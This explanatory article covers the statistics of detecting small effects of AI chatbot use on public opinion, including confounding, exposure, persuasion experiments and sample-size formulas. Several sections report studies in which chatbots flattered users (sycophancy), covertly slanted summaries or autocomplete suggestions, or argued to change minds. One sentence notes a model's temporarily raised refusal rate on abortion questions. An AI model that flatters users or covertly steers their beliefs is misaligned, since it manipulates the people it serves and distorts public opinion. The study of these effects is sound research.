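# Detecting Small Effects of AI Use on Public Beliefs: Statistical Power and Confounding

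## What a population-level belief effect is and what can hide it

AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT answer questions and write text in ordinary language. People consult them about health, work, money and politics, and the answers sometimes change what those people believe. If many users shift slightly in the same direction, a country's average opinion can shift too. That shift is hard to measure because each person's change may be small, and because public opinion moves for many other reasons while AI use spreads.

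In Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel W169* (2025), a survey of 5,085 US adults, 59% favoured building more nuclear plants, up from 57% two years earlier. Over the same two years, the share of adults who had ever used ChatGPT rose from 18% to 34%, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). These figures can't show whether AI caused any of the two-point rise in support for nuclear plants.

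| Year | Favour more nuclear plants | Put wind and solar ahead of fossil fuels | Have ever used ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 43% | 79% | not yet released |
| 2021 | 50% | 71% | not yet released |
| 2022 (May) | 54% | 67% | not yet released |
| 2023 | 57% | 67% | 18% |
| 2024 | 56% | 64% | 23% |
| 2025 | 59% | 60% | 34% |

Suppose someone asks a chatbot about electricity prices and ends up slightly more in favour of nuclear reactors. The *belief effect* is the difference between what she believes now and what she would have believed without using AI. The *population shift* is the change AI causes in the average belief of the whole public, including people who do not use it. If only the 34% in Pew's survey used AI, and it made each of them one percentage point more likely to favour new plants, the population shift would be 0.34 of a point, provided nobody else's views changed. For AI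 to explain the entire two-point rise in this way, starting from no effect in 2023, it would have had to shift the average user by about six points.

Researchers often express such effects in *standard deviation (SD) units*, dividing the effect by the spread of the public's answers, to compare questions with different scales. On a yes/no question that splits the public evenly, the standard deviation is 50 percentage points, so one point is 0.02 SD. The rise in support for nuclear power is therefore about 0.04 SD.

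Both definitions depend on what people would have believed in 2025 if AI assistants had never existed. No survey can measure this missing counterfactual. The obvious substitute is to extend the trend from earlier polls, but the same poll question gives different estimates of AI's effect depending on which trend is extended. Pew's May 2022 poll was its last before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Support for nuclear power rose from 43% in 2016 to 54% in 2022, and at that pace it would have reached 59.5% in 2025. The actual figure was 59%, which would mean AI had roughly no effect. But support was also 43% in 2020, and the pace from 2020 to 2022 would have brought it to 70.5%, which would mean AI lowered support by more than eleven points. An analyst who thinks support had stopped rising by 2022 would expect 54% and attribute a five-point increase to AI.

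### Trend, selection and noise

A *secular trend* is a slow movement of opinion that would have happened without AI. The third column of the table shows what may be a large one. Pew Research Center's *Americans' Shifting Views on Energy Issues* (2026) reports that the share of Americans who put wind and solar ahead of fossil fuels had fallen to 57% by March 2026. Most of the decline since 2020 came from Republicans, who went from 65% to 28%. ChatGPT use rose during the second half of that decline, so a simple correlation would suggest that chatbots reduce support for wind and solar, but party politics is a much likelier explanation.

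The rival causes are less partisan for nuclear power. Support rose by 15 points among Democrats and 16 among Republicans between 2020 and 2025, and politicians in both parties back expansion, according to Pew Research Center's *Support for expanding nuclear power is up in both parties since 2020* (2025). Pew also mentions technology companies' interest in reviving closed plants, including Three Mile Island, to power AI data centres. News about electricity demand could therefore change minds as chatbot use spreads, even if no chatbot persuaded anyone. This is an example of *confounding*, in which an analyst mistakes the effect on belief of some other difference between periods or groups for the effect of AI.

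Comparing users with non-users in a single year removes the trend, since both groups lived through the same news, but it introduces *selection into use*: people who take up AI tend to differ beforehand from those who do not. In Pew's 2025 survey, 74% of men and 44% of women favoured more nuclear plants. Suppose that men make up 60% of AI users and 45% of non-users, and that AI has no effect on anyone. Then 62.0% of users and 57.5% of non-users would favour more nuclear plants. This 4.5-point gap is more than twice the rise that started the inquiry, and it comes entirely from the different share of men in each group. An analyst can adjust for sex, but curiosity about technology or trust in engineers is harder to adjust for because surveys rarely ask about it.

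Measurement noise can also hide an effect. Pew gives its 2025 survey a margin of error of 1.6 points. Its 2023 survey was larger, with 10,329 adults. If the two samples were independent and weighting reduced their precision by the same proportion, the margin of error on the change between them is just under two points. The reported two-point rise is therefore barely distinguishable from zero, and because Pew rounds to whole points, the unrounded rise could be anywhere from one point to three.

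Survey method and question wording can affect poll results, as sampling does. Pew's 2023 survey ran entirely online, but in 2025 some people answered by telephone. In 2024 Pew asked random halves of one sample different versions of its energy-priority question; 65% chose the renewable option in the older wording and 62% in the newer. Gallup asked about the use of nuclear power in general and found a six-point rise in support from 2023 to 2025, compared with Pew's two-point rise, as reported in The Post Millennial's *Support for nuclear energy in US approaches record high*. In survey research, a measure's *reliability* is the share of its variation that reflects real differences between people rather than error of this kind.

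### Pushes that add up and pushes that cancel

A small effect matters for a population when it has the same direction for most people. If an assistant moves each of 100 million adults one point up a 100-point scale of support for some policy, the average rises by one point. If it instead moves each of them ten points, up or down according to separate coin tosses, the average typically changes by only ten points divided by the square root of 100 million, or a thousandth of a point.

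Some evidence suggests that real assistants are more like the first case, at least on policy questions. *DeliberationBench* (2026) measured people's beliefs on 65 policy questions before and after conversations with language models, the systems that underlie chatbots. Beliefs shifted on a broad range of topics, and the models did not differ significantly in how they shifted them, though a study can miss differences that exist. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) had nine models from five families draft or improve social media posts on 13 contested topics, such as nuclear energy. The models were told to preserve the writer's voice and meaning, but they still shifted the opinions expressed in the posts, largely in the same directions. Tsirtsis and colleagues suggest overlapping training data as a reason. If so, competition between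 brands will not make these effects cancel out.

An assistant that agrees with everyone can widen the gap between opposing camps while barely changing the average opinion. Suppose it moves supporters of a policy five points further up the scale and opponents five points further down. If the public is evenly divided, the average stays the same while the gap grows by ten points. With a 60–40 split, the average moves one point towards the majority. A yes/no poll would detect no change in either case, because nobody has changed sides. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) criticises much of the experimental literature for recording only whether people switched their stance or accepted a recommendation, which misses smaller changes that could accumulate.

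Researchers call such agreeable behaviour sycophancy, and its effect on the spread of opinion is in dispute. Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, ran three experiments with 3,285 people on political topics. They randomly assigned participants to an ordinary chatbot, one instructed to validate their views, or one instructed to challenge them (Tech Policy Press, *What Research Says About AI Sycophancy*). They found that sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and increased their overconfidence.

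Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found something close to the opposite. They gave 1,500 people decisions drawn from a set of 30, including investments, forecasts and support for public policies, and asked which way they were leaning. Before deciding, participants chatted with an ordinary chatbot, a more sycophantic one, or neither. The ordinary chatbot offered 63% more arguments for a person's leaning than against it. Even so, people who had started with opposite leanings ended up 0.22 SD closer together than they did without a chat. Extra sycophancy weakened this convergence but did not drive people significantly further apart than having no chat. Conlon and Schwardmann argue that the chatbot's information outweighed its flattery. They also note that the ordinary models in Rathje and colleagues' experiments had no effect on political attitudes, and that the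 shifts came from chatbots with special instructions.

The two sets of results may therefore conflict less than their headline findings suggest. Conlon and Schwardmann mostly measured choices, many of them remote from politics, and entrenched opinions on abortion or gun control could well respond differently. People can also become more or less certain without changing their position. In a rule-guessing task in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), ordinary chatbots inflated people's confidence in their guesses as much as chatbots instructed to confirm those guesses did. A study that reports only average opinion would miss changes in certainty and any widening or narrowing in the spread of opinion.

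### Exposure without use

By February 2026 about half of US adults used AI chatbots, according to Pew Research Center's *About half of U.S. adults now use AI chatbots*. The other half are a flawed comparison group because they are exposed to AI too. *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence* (Parikh, McCormick and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes *personal exposure*, a person's own deliberate use of AI, from *ambient exposure*, which is contact with AI output through other people, media and institutions. The distinction is borrowed from research on air pollution, which separates the concentration of a pollutant in a city from the dose each resident breathes in. Someone who has never opened a chatbot may read a news feed that an algorithm arranged, see a doctor who consults an AI tool, or hear what a relative learned from ChatGPT. The paper is about health and acknowledges that the two categories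 overlap (scrolling through a curated feed is a bit of both), but the distinction also applies to beliefs.

Suppose half the public uses AI and their beliefs shift three points because of it, while the beliefs of the other half shift one point through ambient exposure. The population shift is two points. An analyst who treats non-users as unexposed finds a gap of two points between the groups, multiplies it by the half who use AI, and reports a shift of one point. This is half the true effect, because the comparison group was also affected. Experiments have a version of the same problem, called interference, when one participant's use of AI changes the beliefs of another.

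How large ambient exposure might become is mostly a matter for models so far. Tsirtsis and colleagues adapted a standard model of opinion in networks, in which each person repeatedly averages an original opinion with the opinions of neighbours. An AI system edits what the neighbours appear to think. In the simplest version everyone uses the AI, everyone is equally stubborn, and influence is balanced across the network. The shift in average opinion then equals the bias of a single round of editing multiplied by

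$$\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda+(1-\lambda)(1-m)}$$

where λ is the weight people keep on their original opinion and *m* is the fraction of an opinion that survives the edit, the rest coming from the AI's own neutral point. With λ = 0.3 and *m* = 0.9 the multiplier is about 1.9, so an edit that tilts opinion by one point ends up moving the average by almost two. The extra movement arises because people respond to tilted posts and then write posts of their own, which the AI tilts again.

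Tsirtsis and colleagues also ran a simulation on a real Twitter network of about 80,000 accounts, in which only 60% of users let an AI edit their posts. The average opinion moved by up to 8.9 times the one-off bias. Nobody has observed this in a real public, and the figure depends heavily on how stubborn one assumes people are. The mechanism does have some experimental support. *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (2025) found that placing a language model in a network led members to update their beliefs, in that case towards the truth.

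The exposure also changes over time. People who used ChatGPT in 2023 and people who used it in 2025 used different models, and developers can change a model's behaviour between releases without announcing it. In *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information*, Metaxa and Engler (2026) describe a system they run that asks chatbots the same questions on hundreds of topics every week. In September 2025, while the Texas legislature debated a bill on abortion medication, the system recorded a higher refusal rate for prompts about abortion from one OpenAI model, GPT-5. The rate returned to normal a week later. A survey that asked only whether people used AI would have missed this change. Because of personalisation, two people can also get different answers to the same question from the same product on the same day. If nobody asked a question at the time, researchers cannot later recover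 the answer a chatbot would have given.

### Random error, bias and power

*Random error* comes from chance, such as who happened to be sampled, and it averages out as the sample grows. *Bias* pushes the estimate in the same direction every time. Muhlenberg College's *National Survey on Energy and the Environment Key Findings Report, Fall 2025* (2025) gives a margin of error of five points, which covers only sampling error, and warns that question wording and other fielding issues can introduce further error or bias.

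The earlier example with men and women shows why the distinction between random error and bias matters. AI had no effect in that example, but the make-up of the two groups produced a gap of 4.5 points. With 500 users and 500 non-users, the margin of error on the gap is about 6.2 points, so a careful analyst would report no clear difference. With 50,000 people in each group, the margin shrinks to about 0.6 points, but the gap is still 4.5 points because a larger sample does not reduce bias. The analyst would now confidently report an effect that does not exist.

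Researchers can reduce bias with a better study design, most famously random assignment, and random error with more people or better questions. They measure how well a study copes with random error by its *statistical power*, the probability that it reports a significant effect when an effect of a given size exists. "Significant" usually means significant at the 5% level, at which a study would report an effect about one time in twenty even if none existed. The *minimum detectable effect* is the smallest true effect that a study would detect with 80% power at that level. If a study's minimum detectable effect is two points, a null result provides almost no evidence about a shift of a third of a point, because the study would probably have found nothing whether or not the shift occurred.

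People in a randomized experiment do not always do what the researcher assigned them to do. Some of those given access to an assistant never open it, and some of those without access find another one. The *intention-to-treat effect* is the difference between the groups as randomly assigned, whether or not people complied. Noncompliance usually makes it smaller than the effect on those who used the assistant. Researchers accept this because if they dropped the people who never opened the assistant, the remaining users would again be a self-selected group.

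## Short experiments and the size of effect to look for

Researchers need a rough idea of the true effect's size to judge whether a study's minimum detectable effect is small enough. Most of the evidence on size comes from single-session experiments, in which people talk to a chatbot, or read or write something with its help, and answer questions about the topic within minutes. The effects range from about 0.05 to 0.5 SD, and only a small part of that would show up in a national poll.

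### Models told to persuade

The largest of these projects tested models that were explicitly instructed to change people's minds. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, ran three experiments with UK adults recruited online between December 2024 and May 2025. The experiments included 42,357 different people, though the paper reports 76,977 participants because it counts some people more than once. Across the experiments, 19 models argued for positions on 707 political issues.

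Participants rated their agreement with statements about one issue on a 0–100 scale. The treatment group then talked with a model instructed to argue for a set position, while the control group had no persuasive conversation. Everyone then rated the statements again. People could stop after two turns and still collect their fee, but conversations lasted seven turns and nine minutes on average. The persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups' final ratings, adjusted for their initial ratings.

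The effect varied widely from model to model. The smallest model, a version of Alibaba's Qwen with half a billion parameters, moved people by 1.2 points, which is not clearly different from zero. In the third experiment, the August 2024 release of OpenAI's GPT-4o moved people by 8.6 points and the March 2025 release by 11.8. Hackenburg and colleagues treat those two releases as equal in scale and attribute the gap to post-training, the later stage of training that shapes how a model responds. An effect size measured on one release may therefore be wrong for the next, even when the product keeps its name.

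Telling models to rely on facts and evidence produced an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when they were told only to be as persuasive as possible. Giving models personal information about the participant added only 0.4 points. If we assume that answers on the 0–100 scale have a standard deviation of 30 points, which is reasonable for a scale of this kind, the two GPT-4o effects are roughly 0.3 and 0.4 SD.

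Hackenburg and colleagues questioned participants from the first experiment again a month later. The table shows the effects for people who answered both times.

| Treatment | Effect straight afterwards | Effect one month later | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o conversation, ten issues | 8.8 points | 3.2 points | 36% |
| GPT-4o conversation, much wider set of issues | 9.0 points | 3.8 points | 42% |
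| 200-word message by GPT-4o, ten issues | 6.1 points | 3.0 points | 50% |

On the day of the experiment, a conversation about one of the ten issues shifted opinion by almost three points more than the written message did. A month later, the conversation and the message had nearly equal effects, at 3.2 and 3.0 points. The advantage of conversation is one of the project's headline findings, but it adds little to the size of the lasting shift in opinion.

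Views of famous politicians moved less. In *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, Lin, Rand and colleagues had models argue for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris in conversations with American voters before the 2024 presidential election, and ran further experiments in Canada and Poland. An earlier draft covered only the United States, and the referees' reports on it describe more than 2,000 participants in the presidential experiment and shifts of 2 to 3 points on a 0–100 scale. About a third of the effect remained more than a month later. Presidential preferences cluster near the two ends of the scale, so their standard deviation is large. If it is 40 points, the shifts are between 0.05 and 0.08 SD.

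One referee pointed out that someone who goes from 100 to 98 has conceded little, and asked how many people had crossed the midpoint. Another thought that volunteers who agree to talk to a chatbot for several minutes may be more open to its arguments than voters in an actual campaign, who are distracted and may be cynical.

### Slant that users did not ask for

People often ask an assistant to explain something or help them write, and the answer may lean one way politically without their noticing. In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) tested whether this kind of slant changes opinions. Their 1,912 participants were sampled to match the US population on several characteristics. Each person read summaries of the Seattle General Strike of 1919 and the 1968 student protests that led to ethnic studies departments.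 The summaries were all factually accurate and came from either Wikipedia or GPT-4o. The GPT-4o summaries had either the model's default framing or a deliberately liberal or conservative one.

After each summary, participants gave their views on related questions, such as whether strikes are appropriate. Shu and colleagues scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal). Readers of the default GPT-4o summaries averaged 3.57 and Wikipedia readers averaged 3.47, a difference of 0.14 SD. The deliberate liberal framing moved opinion 0.28 SD in the liberal direction, about twice as far as the default summaries did. The deliberate conservative framing moved it 0.13 SD in the conservative direction, about the same distance as the default.

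The 0.14 SD estimate is uncertain. If the four groups were equal in size, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.01 to 0.27 SD. When Shu and colleagues analyzed liberal, moderate and conservative readers separately, the default summaries had no significant effect in any group. Smaller groups make a real effect easier to miss, but a Bayesian analysis also found moderate evidence that there was none. The experiment covered only two events, although GPT-4o produced liberal-leaning default summaries for many similar ones.

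The 0.14 SD effect on beliefs is also relative to reading Wikipedia. It could be larger or smaller for someone who would otherwise have asked a teacher or not looked for information at all.

Writing assistants can produce much larger effects when their bias is strong. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes two experiments that Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues published in *Science Advances*, with a total of 2,582 participants. In the first, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardised testing. One group wrote unaided. Another saw suggested phrases as they typed and could accept them by pressing tab. GPT-3.5 generated these phrases, with instructions to favour testing. A third group read a list of the model's arguments before writing.

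People who saw suggestions ended up nearly half a point closer to the model's position on a five-point scale than people who wrote unaided. With a standard deviation of one point, that is nearly 0.5 SD. Reading the list had a weaker effect. About 30% of the people offered suggestions accepted none of them, and their opinions shifted too. This group was self-selected, but people who turn down every pro-testing suggestion would probably be more hostile to testing than average, so self-selection is a less likely explanation for the shift.

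The second experiment measured the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Opinions moved towards the bias of the suggestions, which this time came from GPT-4, while the control group's did not move. Warning people about the bias beforehand made no difference. Opinions also shifted across topics among people who ignored the suggested text, according to Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) had already reported such an effect with the older GPT-3.

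The history experiment by Shu and colleagues tested GPT-4o's default slant, whereas Williams-Ceci and colleagues deliberately biased the assistant in their writing experiment and measured how people responded. The half-point estimate from the writing experiment helps show what a biased assistant could do, but it can't be used as the effect of the assistants people have now.

### Why these effects are easy to detect

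In each of these experiments, everyone in the treatment group sees the message. In ordinary life, only some people do. If 13% of a group sees a message that shifts each of those people by ten points, the group's average shifts by 1.3 points, and random variation among the other 87% makes that shift harder to detect.

In short experiments, the survey question is also about the same topic as the message. For example, people read about a strike and then give their opinion of strikes. But someone who uses an assistant all year may ask it about tax forms, a rash and the history of Portugal, while a national survey asks about nuclear power. Even a large effect on their views about Portugal would not show up in that survey.

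Experimenters usually measure belief within minutes, while the arguments are fresh and before participants have heard counterarguments. Hackenburg and colleagues' follow-up suggests that more than half of a conversation's effect disappears in the following month. Some of the immediate effect may not be a change of belief, because participants can guess what a study is about and give the answer they think the researchers want. Williams-Ceci and colleagues added unrelated questions to their survey to make its purpose harder to guess.

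Measuring each person's opinion beforehand also helps, because it lets researchers remove much of the variation between people that is unrelated to the treatment. Pollsters who interview a new sample each year don't have this baseline.

### From a laboratory effect to a population shift

A rough conversion multiplies three numbers:

$$\text{population shift} = d \times r \times p$$

Here *d* is the average effect on an exposed person, *r* is the share of the public exposed, and *p* is the share of the effect that persists until the survey.

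This example uses *d* = 0.2 SD, which is above the estimate for default history summaries and below the effect of a GPT-4o conversation designed to persuade. It uses *r* = 0.13 because the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, estimated that 13% of eligible voters had used chatbots for political information before the 2024 general election. Hackenburg and colleagues' one-month results suggest that *p* is about 0.4. The product is 0.2 × 0.13 × 0.4 = 0.0104, or about 0.01 SD, which is half a percentage point on an evenly split yes/no question.

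The last step slightly overstates the effect, because a standard deviation on a 0–100 scale doesn't translate exactly into one on a yes/no question. If underlying opinions follow a bell curve and people answer yes when they are above the middle, a shift of 0.01 SD changes the answers of about 0.4% of the public. Where opinion is bunched at the two extremes, as it is for presidential candidates, even fewer people are close enough to the middle to change their answer.

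Changing the inputs changes the answer a lot:

| Assumption | Effect per exposed person | Share exposed | Share persisting | Population shift | Evenly split yes/no item |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration above | 0.20 SD | 13% | 0.4 | 0.010 SD | 0.5 points |
| Only a fifth of those people ask about the issue in the poll | 0.20 SD | 2.6% | 0.4 | 0.002 SD | 0.1 points |
| Default slant reaches half the public | 0.14 SD | 50% | 0.4 | 0.028 SD | 1.4 points |
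| Deliberate persuasion reaches half the public | 0.30 SD | 50% | 0.4 | 0.060 SD | 3.0 points |

For a single issue in 2024, the second row is probably closer to the truth than the first. The 13% includes anyone who sought any political information, and most of them will not have asked about the particular policy in a given poll. But the estimate is old for a technology that has spread this quickly. Pew found that about half of US adults used chatbots by February 2026, which gives a loose upper limit on direct exposure there because it counts use for any purpose. The last row only illustrates the arithmetic, since it would require half the public to have a persuasive conversation arguing for the same side of the same issue.

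Researchers looking for a population shift should therefore plan for an effect near 0.01 SD, about a twentieth of the laboratory effect they started from. The sample they need grows much faster than the effect shrinks.

### Where the multiplication can go wrong

The formula counts one exposure per person, but people use assistants repeatedly. *AI's hidden bias*, an AlphaGalileo press release on the history experiment, warns that modest effects "could compound" with frequent use. How much they compound depends on what happens to them after the first month, which Hackenburg and colleagues' follow-up does not cover.

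A one-month follow-up cannot show whether the remaining effect will keep fading or last, and with repeated use these two possibilities lead to very different totals. Suppose someone has one session a month on the same issue, each session shifts her opinion 0.2 SD in the same direction, and 40% of that shift remains a month later. If the remainder keeps shrinking at the same rate, her opinion levels off about 0.13 SD from where it would have been, measured a month after her latest session. If the remaining 40% is permanent, twelve sessions add up to 0.96 SD. With 13% of the public in the same situation, the population shift is 0.9 points if the effect keeps fading and 6.2 points if it lasts.

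There is some reason to expect the lower end for any single issue. Hackenburg and colleagues found that models persuaded mainly by supplying information. Across their prompting strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with a further 0.3 of a point. A second conversation that repeats the same claims therefore adds less. But an assistant that leans the same way on hundreds of subjects would take longer to run out of new claims, so its effect on someone's general outlook might keep growing. An eight-week experiment in stealth persuasion comes closer to this situation than a single session can.

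Opposing messages reduce the average shift. If 60% of exposed people meet arguments for a policy and 40% meet equally strong arguments against it, the net shift is only a fifth as large as it would be if all the arguments were on one side, so half a point becomes a tenth of a point. Election campaigns on both sides would presumably use persuasive chatbots, so large effects on individuals could leave the totals almost unchanged. The default slant of models is less likely to cancel out. Shu and colleagues found the same lean in GPT-4o's accounts of a wide range of events, and Tsirtsis and colleagues found that models from different companies mostly edited opinions in the same direction. Default slant may therefore move a national average more than deliberate persuasion does, even though its effect on each person is weaker.

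The formula also assumes that the people who encounter a message respond like the average participant. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose to Democratic Societies* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to doubt this. Following the political scientist John Zaller, it splits persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and then accepting it. Experiments pay people to receive the message, so they measure only acceptance. Outside the laboratory, people who are more likely to receive a political message tend to be less likely to accept it, because those who follow politics closely hear more arguments and have more reasons ready for rejecting them.

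For example, suppose half the public follows politics closely, and 22% of them ask chatbots about it, compared with 4% of everyone else. The share exposed is still 13%. Suppose also that a session moves the close followers by 0.1 SD and the others by 0.3 SD. An experiment on a cross-section of the public would still give an average effect of 0.2 SD, but most of the people exposed are close followers, who are harder to move. If 40% of the effect persists, as before, the population shift is 0.007 SD, about a third less than the simple multiplication gives.

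According to this argument, AI will rarely move public opinion durably at scale because most people have little interest in political discussion, those who are interested are hard to persuade, rivals respond, and much of the effect fades within weeks. Hackenburg and colleagues accept much of this. They call attention a critical bottleneck and doubt that people would keep up long, information-heavy political conversations with a chatbot outside a survey. Their most persuasive combinations of model and method moved opinion by 15.9 points on average, but people who stop after one reply would not have the conversations that produced this effect.

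The argument holds well for persuasion campaigns, which have to find an audience, but less well for slant in ordinary use. A student who asks for a summary of the Seattle strike is exposed to any slant in it, whatever her interest in politics, and so is someone who accepts a suggested sentence in an email. The share of the public exposed to this kind of slant could therefore approach the share that uses assistants for reading and writing. Persistence is then the uncertain number. Shu and colleagues measured opinions straight after each summary, and Williams-Ceci and colleagues tested only short-term effects, so the 0.4 in the third row of the table is borrowed from conversations in which a model openly argued a case. The effect of unnoticed slant may fade faster than that of an argument, or it may last longer because people never had a reason to question it.

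## How many people a study needs

A population shift of 0.01 SD, or half a percentage point, is far too small for ordinary polls to detect. Pew's 2023 and 2025 surveys had more than 15,000 respondents combined, but under the earlier assumptions about weighting, a change in support for nuclear power had to be about 2.8 points for them to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Detecting a half-point shift would take hundreds of thousands of people, and more if some drop out, ignore their instructions or answer carelessly.

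### The two-group formula

Suppose researchers randomly assign *N* people to two equal groups, give one group an AI assistant, and later ask everyone the same question. Their estimate of the effect is the difference between the two group averages. If answers are in SD units, so that their standard deviation is 1, the average of *N*/2 people has a *standard error* (the typical size of its random error) of √(2/*N*). The errors in the two groups are independent, so their variances add, and the difference has a standard error of

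$$SE=\sqrt{\frac{2}{N}+\frac{2}{N}}=\frac{2}{\sqrt{N}}$$

An estimate is significant at the 5% level if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true effect were exactly 1.96 standard errors, the study would detect it only half the time, because random error would put the estimate below the threshold as often as above it. For 80% power, the true effect must be another 0.84 standard errors beyond the threshold, because 80% of a bell curve lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its centre. The minimum detectable effect is therefore 2.8 standard errors.

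If baseline measures of the belief explain a share *R*² of the variation in later answers, the standard error shrinks to 2√(1 − *R*²)/√*N*. Setting the effect *d* equal to 2.8 of these standard errors and solving for *N* gives

$$N=\frac{4\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,(1-R^2)}{d^2}$$

| True effect | On an evenly split yes/no question | People needed, no baseline measures | People needed, *R*² = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
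| 0.20 SD | 10 points | 784 | 392 |
| 0.05 SD | 2.5 points | 12,544 | 6,272 |
| 0.02 SD | 1 point | 78,400 | 39,200 |
| 0.01 SD | 0.5 points | 313,600 | 156,800 |

Because the formula squares the effect, an effect one-twentieth the size needs 400 times as many people. Hackenburg and colleagues' persuasion experiments had 42,357 different participants. Even a single experiment with all of them, split into two equal groups and with no baseline measures, would have had a minimum detectable effect of 0.027 SD, or 1.4 points.

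DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) did such a calculation for *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*. In their study, 2,144 Americans talked with ChatGPT about an economic misconception that each of them held, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. Some participants first read a warning that ChatGPT was biased against their party, and the strongest warning made the chatbot 28% less persuasive. They had planned for 90% power to detect an effect of 0.15 SD, assuming an *R*² of 0.5, and estimated by simulation that this required 500 people per group. The formula gives a similar figure of 467 per group when 1.28 replaces 0.84 for the higher power.

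The assumption about *R*² was optimistic. The fitted model explained only 15.6% of the variation in final beliefs, probably in part because everyone in the sample had started out agreeing with the misconception, so baseline beliefs varied little. At that *R*², the same plan needs almost 790 people per group. The study had about 536, which gave it roughly 76% power to detect an effect of 0.15 SD. The shortfall did no harm because the warning's actual effect was larger, at 0.22 SD, but the same mistake would be more likely to matter in a study of a much smaller effect.

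### What raises the number

**Unequal groups.** If a share *q* of the participants is in one group, the 4 in the formula becomes 1/(*q*(1 − *q*)). An 80–20 split needs 56% more people than an even one, and a 90–10 split needs 2.8 times as many. The smaller group's average is noisy, so adding people to the larger group does little to make the comparison more precise.

Partial compliance increases the number of people a study needs. About half of US adults already use chatbots, so a control group will contain many users. Suppose 80% of the people offered an assistant use it, and 30% of the control group use one anyway. Random assignment then changes exposure for only half the participants. The intention-to-treat effect is half the effect of AI use on beliefs, so the study needs four times as many people as it would with full compliance. If 60% of the control group use an assistant, assignment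 changes exposure for only a fifth of participants, and the study needs 25 times as many people. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a proposed set of standards for trials that give people access to AI, lists this unsanctioned use by control groups among the main threats to such trials.

The same dilution explains much of the 313,600 participants in the last row of the table. The 0.01 SD effect is an average across the whole public, with a lasting effect of 0.08 SD on 13% of people and no effect on the rest. If researchers could recruit and randomise only people who were going to ask a chatbot about politics, they would need about 4,900 people. But they would have to identify these people in advance, and the result would apply only to them.

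**Reliability.** Some people misread a question, tick the wrong box or give whatever answer comes to mind. Suppose about 15% of respondents, at random, give the answer opposite to their real opinion on an evenly split yes/no question. If the researchers asked everyone twice, the two sets of answers would correlate at 0.5, which is the question's reliability. A true shift of one point would appear as only 0.7 points, because some of the people who changed their minds give the wrong answer. The required sample is inversely proportional to reliability, so it is twice what it would be if everyone answered accurately.

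Asking several questions about the same belief and averaging the answers recovers part of this loss. With *k* questions of reliability *r*, the average has a reliability of

$$\frac{kr}{1+(k-1)r}$$

as long as the errors are independent. Four questions with a reliability of 0.5 give an average with a reliability of 0.8, so the sample has to grow by 25% instead of 100%. This works only if AI shifts the answers to all four questions. If its effect is confined to one of them, averaging dilutes it.

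Better measurement also makes the baseline more useful, because an earlier answer cannot predict the random error in a later one. Suppose people's real opinions before and after the study correlate at 0.9. With a single question of reliability 0.5 in each survey, the observed correlation is 0.45 and *R*² is 0.20. With four such questions, the correlation is 0.72 and *R*² is 0.52. It is therefore reasonable to assume an *R*² of 0.5 for a good multi-question measure over a short period, but not for a single yes/no question.

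**Attrition.** If 20% of participants drop out before the final survey, researchers must recruit 25% more people to keep the same final sample size. The extra recruits restore precision, but they don't remove the bias that arises when different kinds of people drop out of each group. For example, suppose half of each group supports a policy and the assistant changes nobody's mind. In the control group, 20% of both supporters and opponents drop out. In the treatment group, 20% of supporters drop out but 24% of opponents do, perhaps because the assistant annoyed them. Support among those who remain in the treatment group is then 51.3%, which looks like an effect of 1.3 points.

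Researchers often want to know whether AI moves Democrats more than Republicans. Each party's effect is estimated from half the sample, so the difference between the two estimates has twice the standard error of the overall effect. Suppose AI shifts one party by 1.5 points and the other by 0.5. The difference is one point, the same as the average effect, but detecting it takes four times as many people. If the effects are 1.25 and 0.75 points, the difference is only half a point, and detecting it takes 16 times as many people as detecting the average effect.

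In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, the warning had a somewhat larger effect on Democrats than on Republicans, but the difference was not significant. If the experiment had equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, it had 80% power to detect only differences of about 0.31 SD or more. That is larger than the warning's overall effect, so the experiment can't show that the two parties responded alike.

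A study that tests ten unrelated beliefs at the 5% level has a 40% chance of at least one false positive, even if AI affected none of them. The simplest remedy is to divide the significance level by the number of tests. With ten tests, the level becomes 0.5%, the 1.96 in the formula becomes 2.81, and *N* rises by 70%. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends the same 0.5% level for any novel causal claim, so a trial that follows it needs 70% more people even for a single outcome.

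### A budget for a one-point effect

In a hypothetical trial, researchers look for a belief effect of 0.02 SD, or one point, among people whose AI use the trial changes. They measure the belief with four questions before and after the trial, split participants 80/20 between two groups, and track ten beliefs in all. The table shows the penalties multiplied together one at a time.

| Assumption | Multiplier | People needed |
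|---|---|---|
| True effect of 0.02 SD, two equal groups | – | 78,400 |
| Four-question measure with reliability 0.8 | 1.25 | 98,000 |
| Baseline measures with *R*² = 0.5 | 0.5 | 49,000 |
| Assignment changes AI use for half the participants | 4 | 196,000 |
| 80–20 split | 1.56 | 306,000 |
| 20% drop out | 1.25 | 383,000 |
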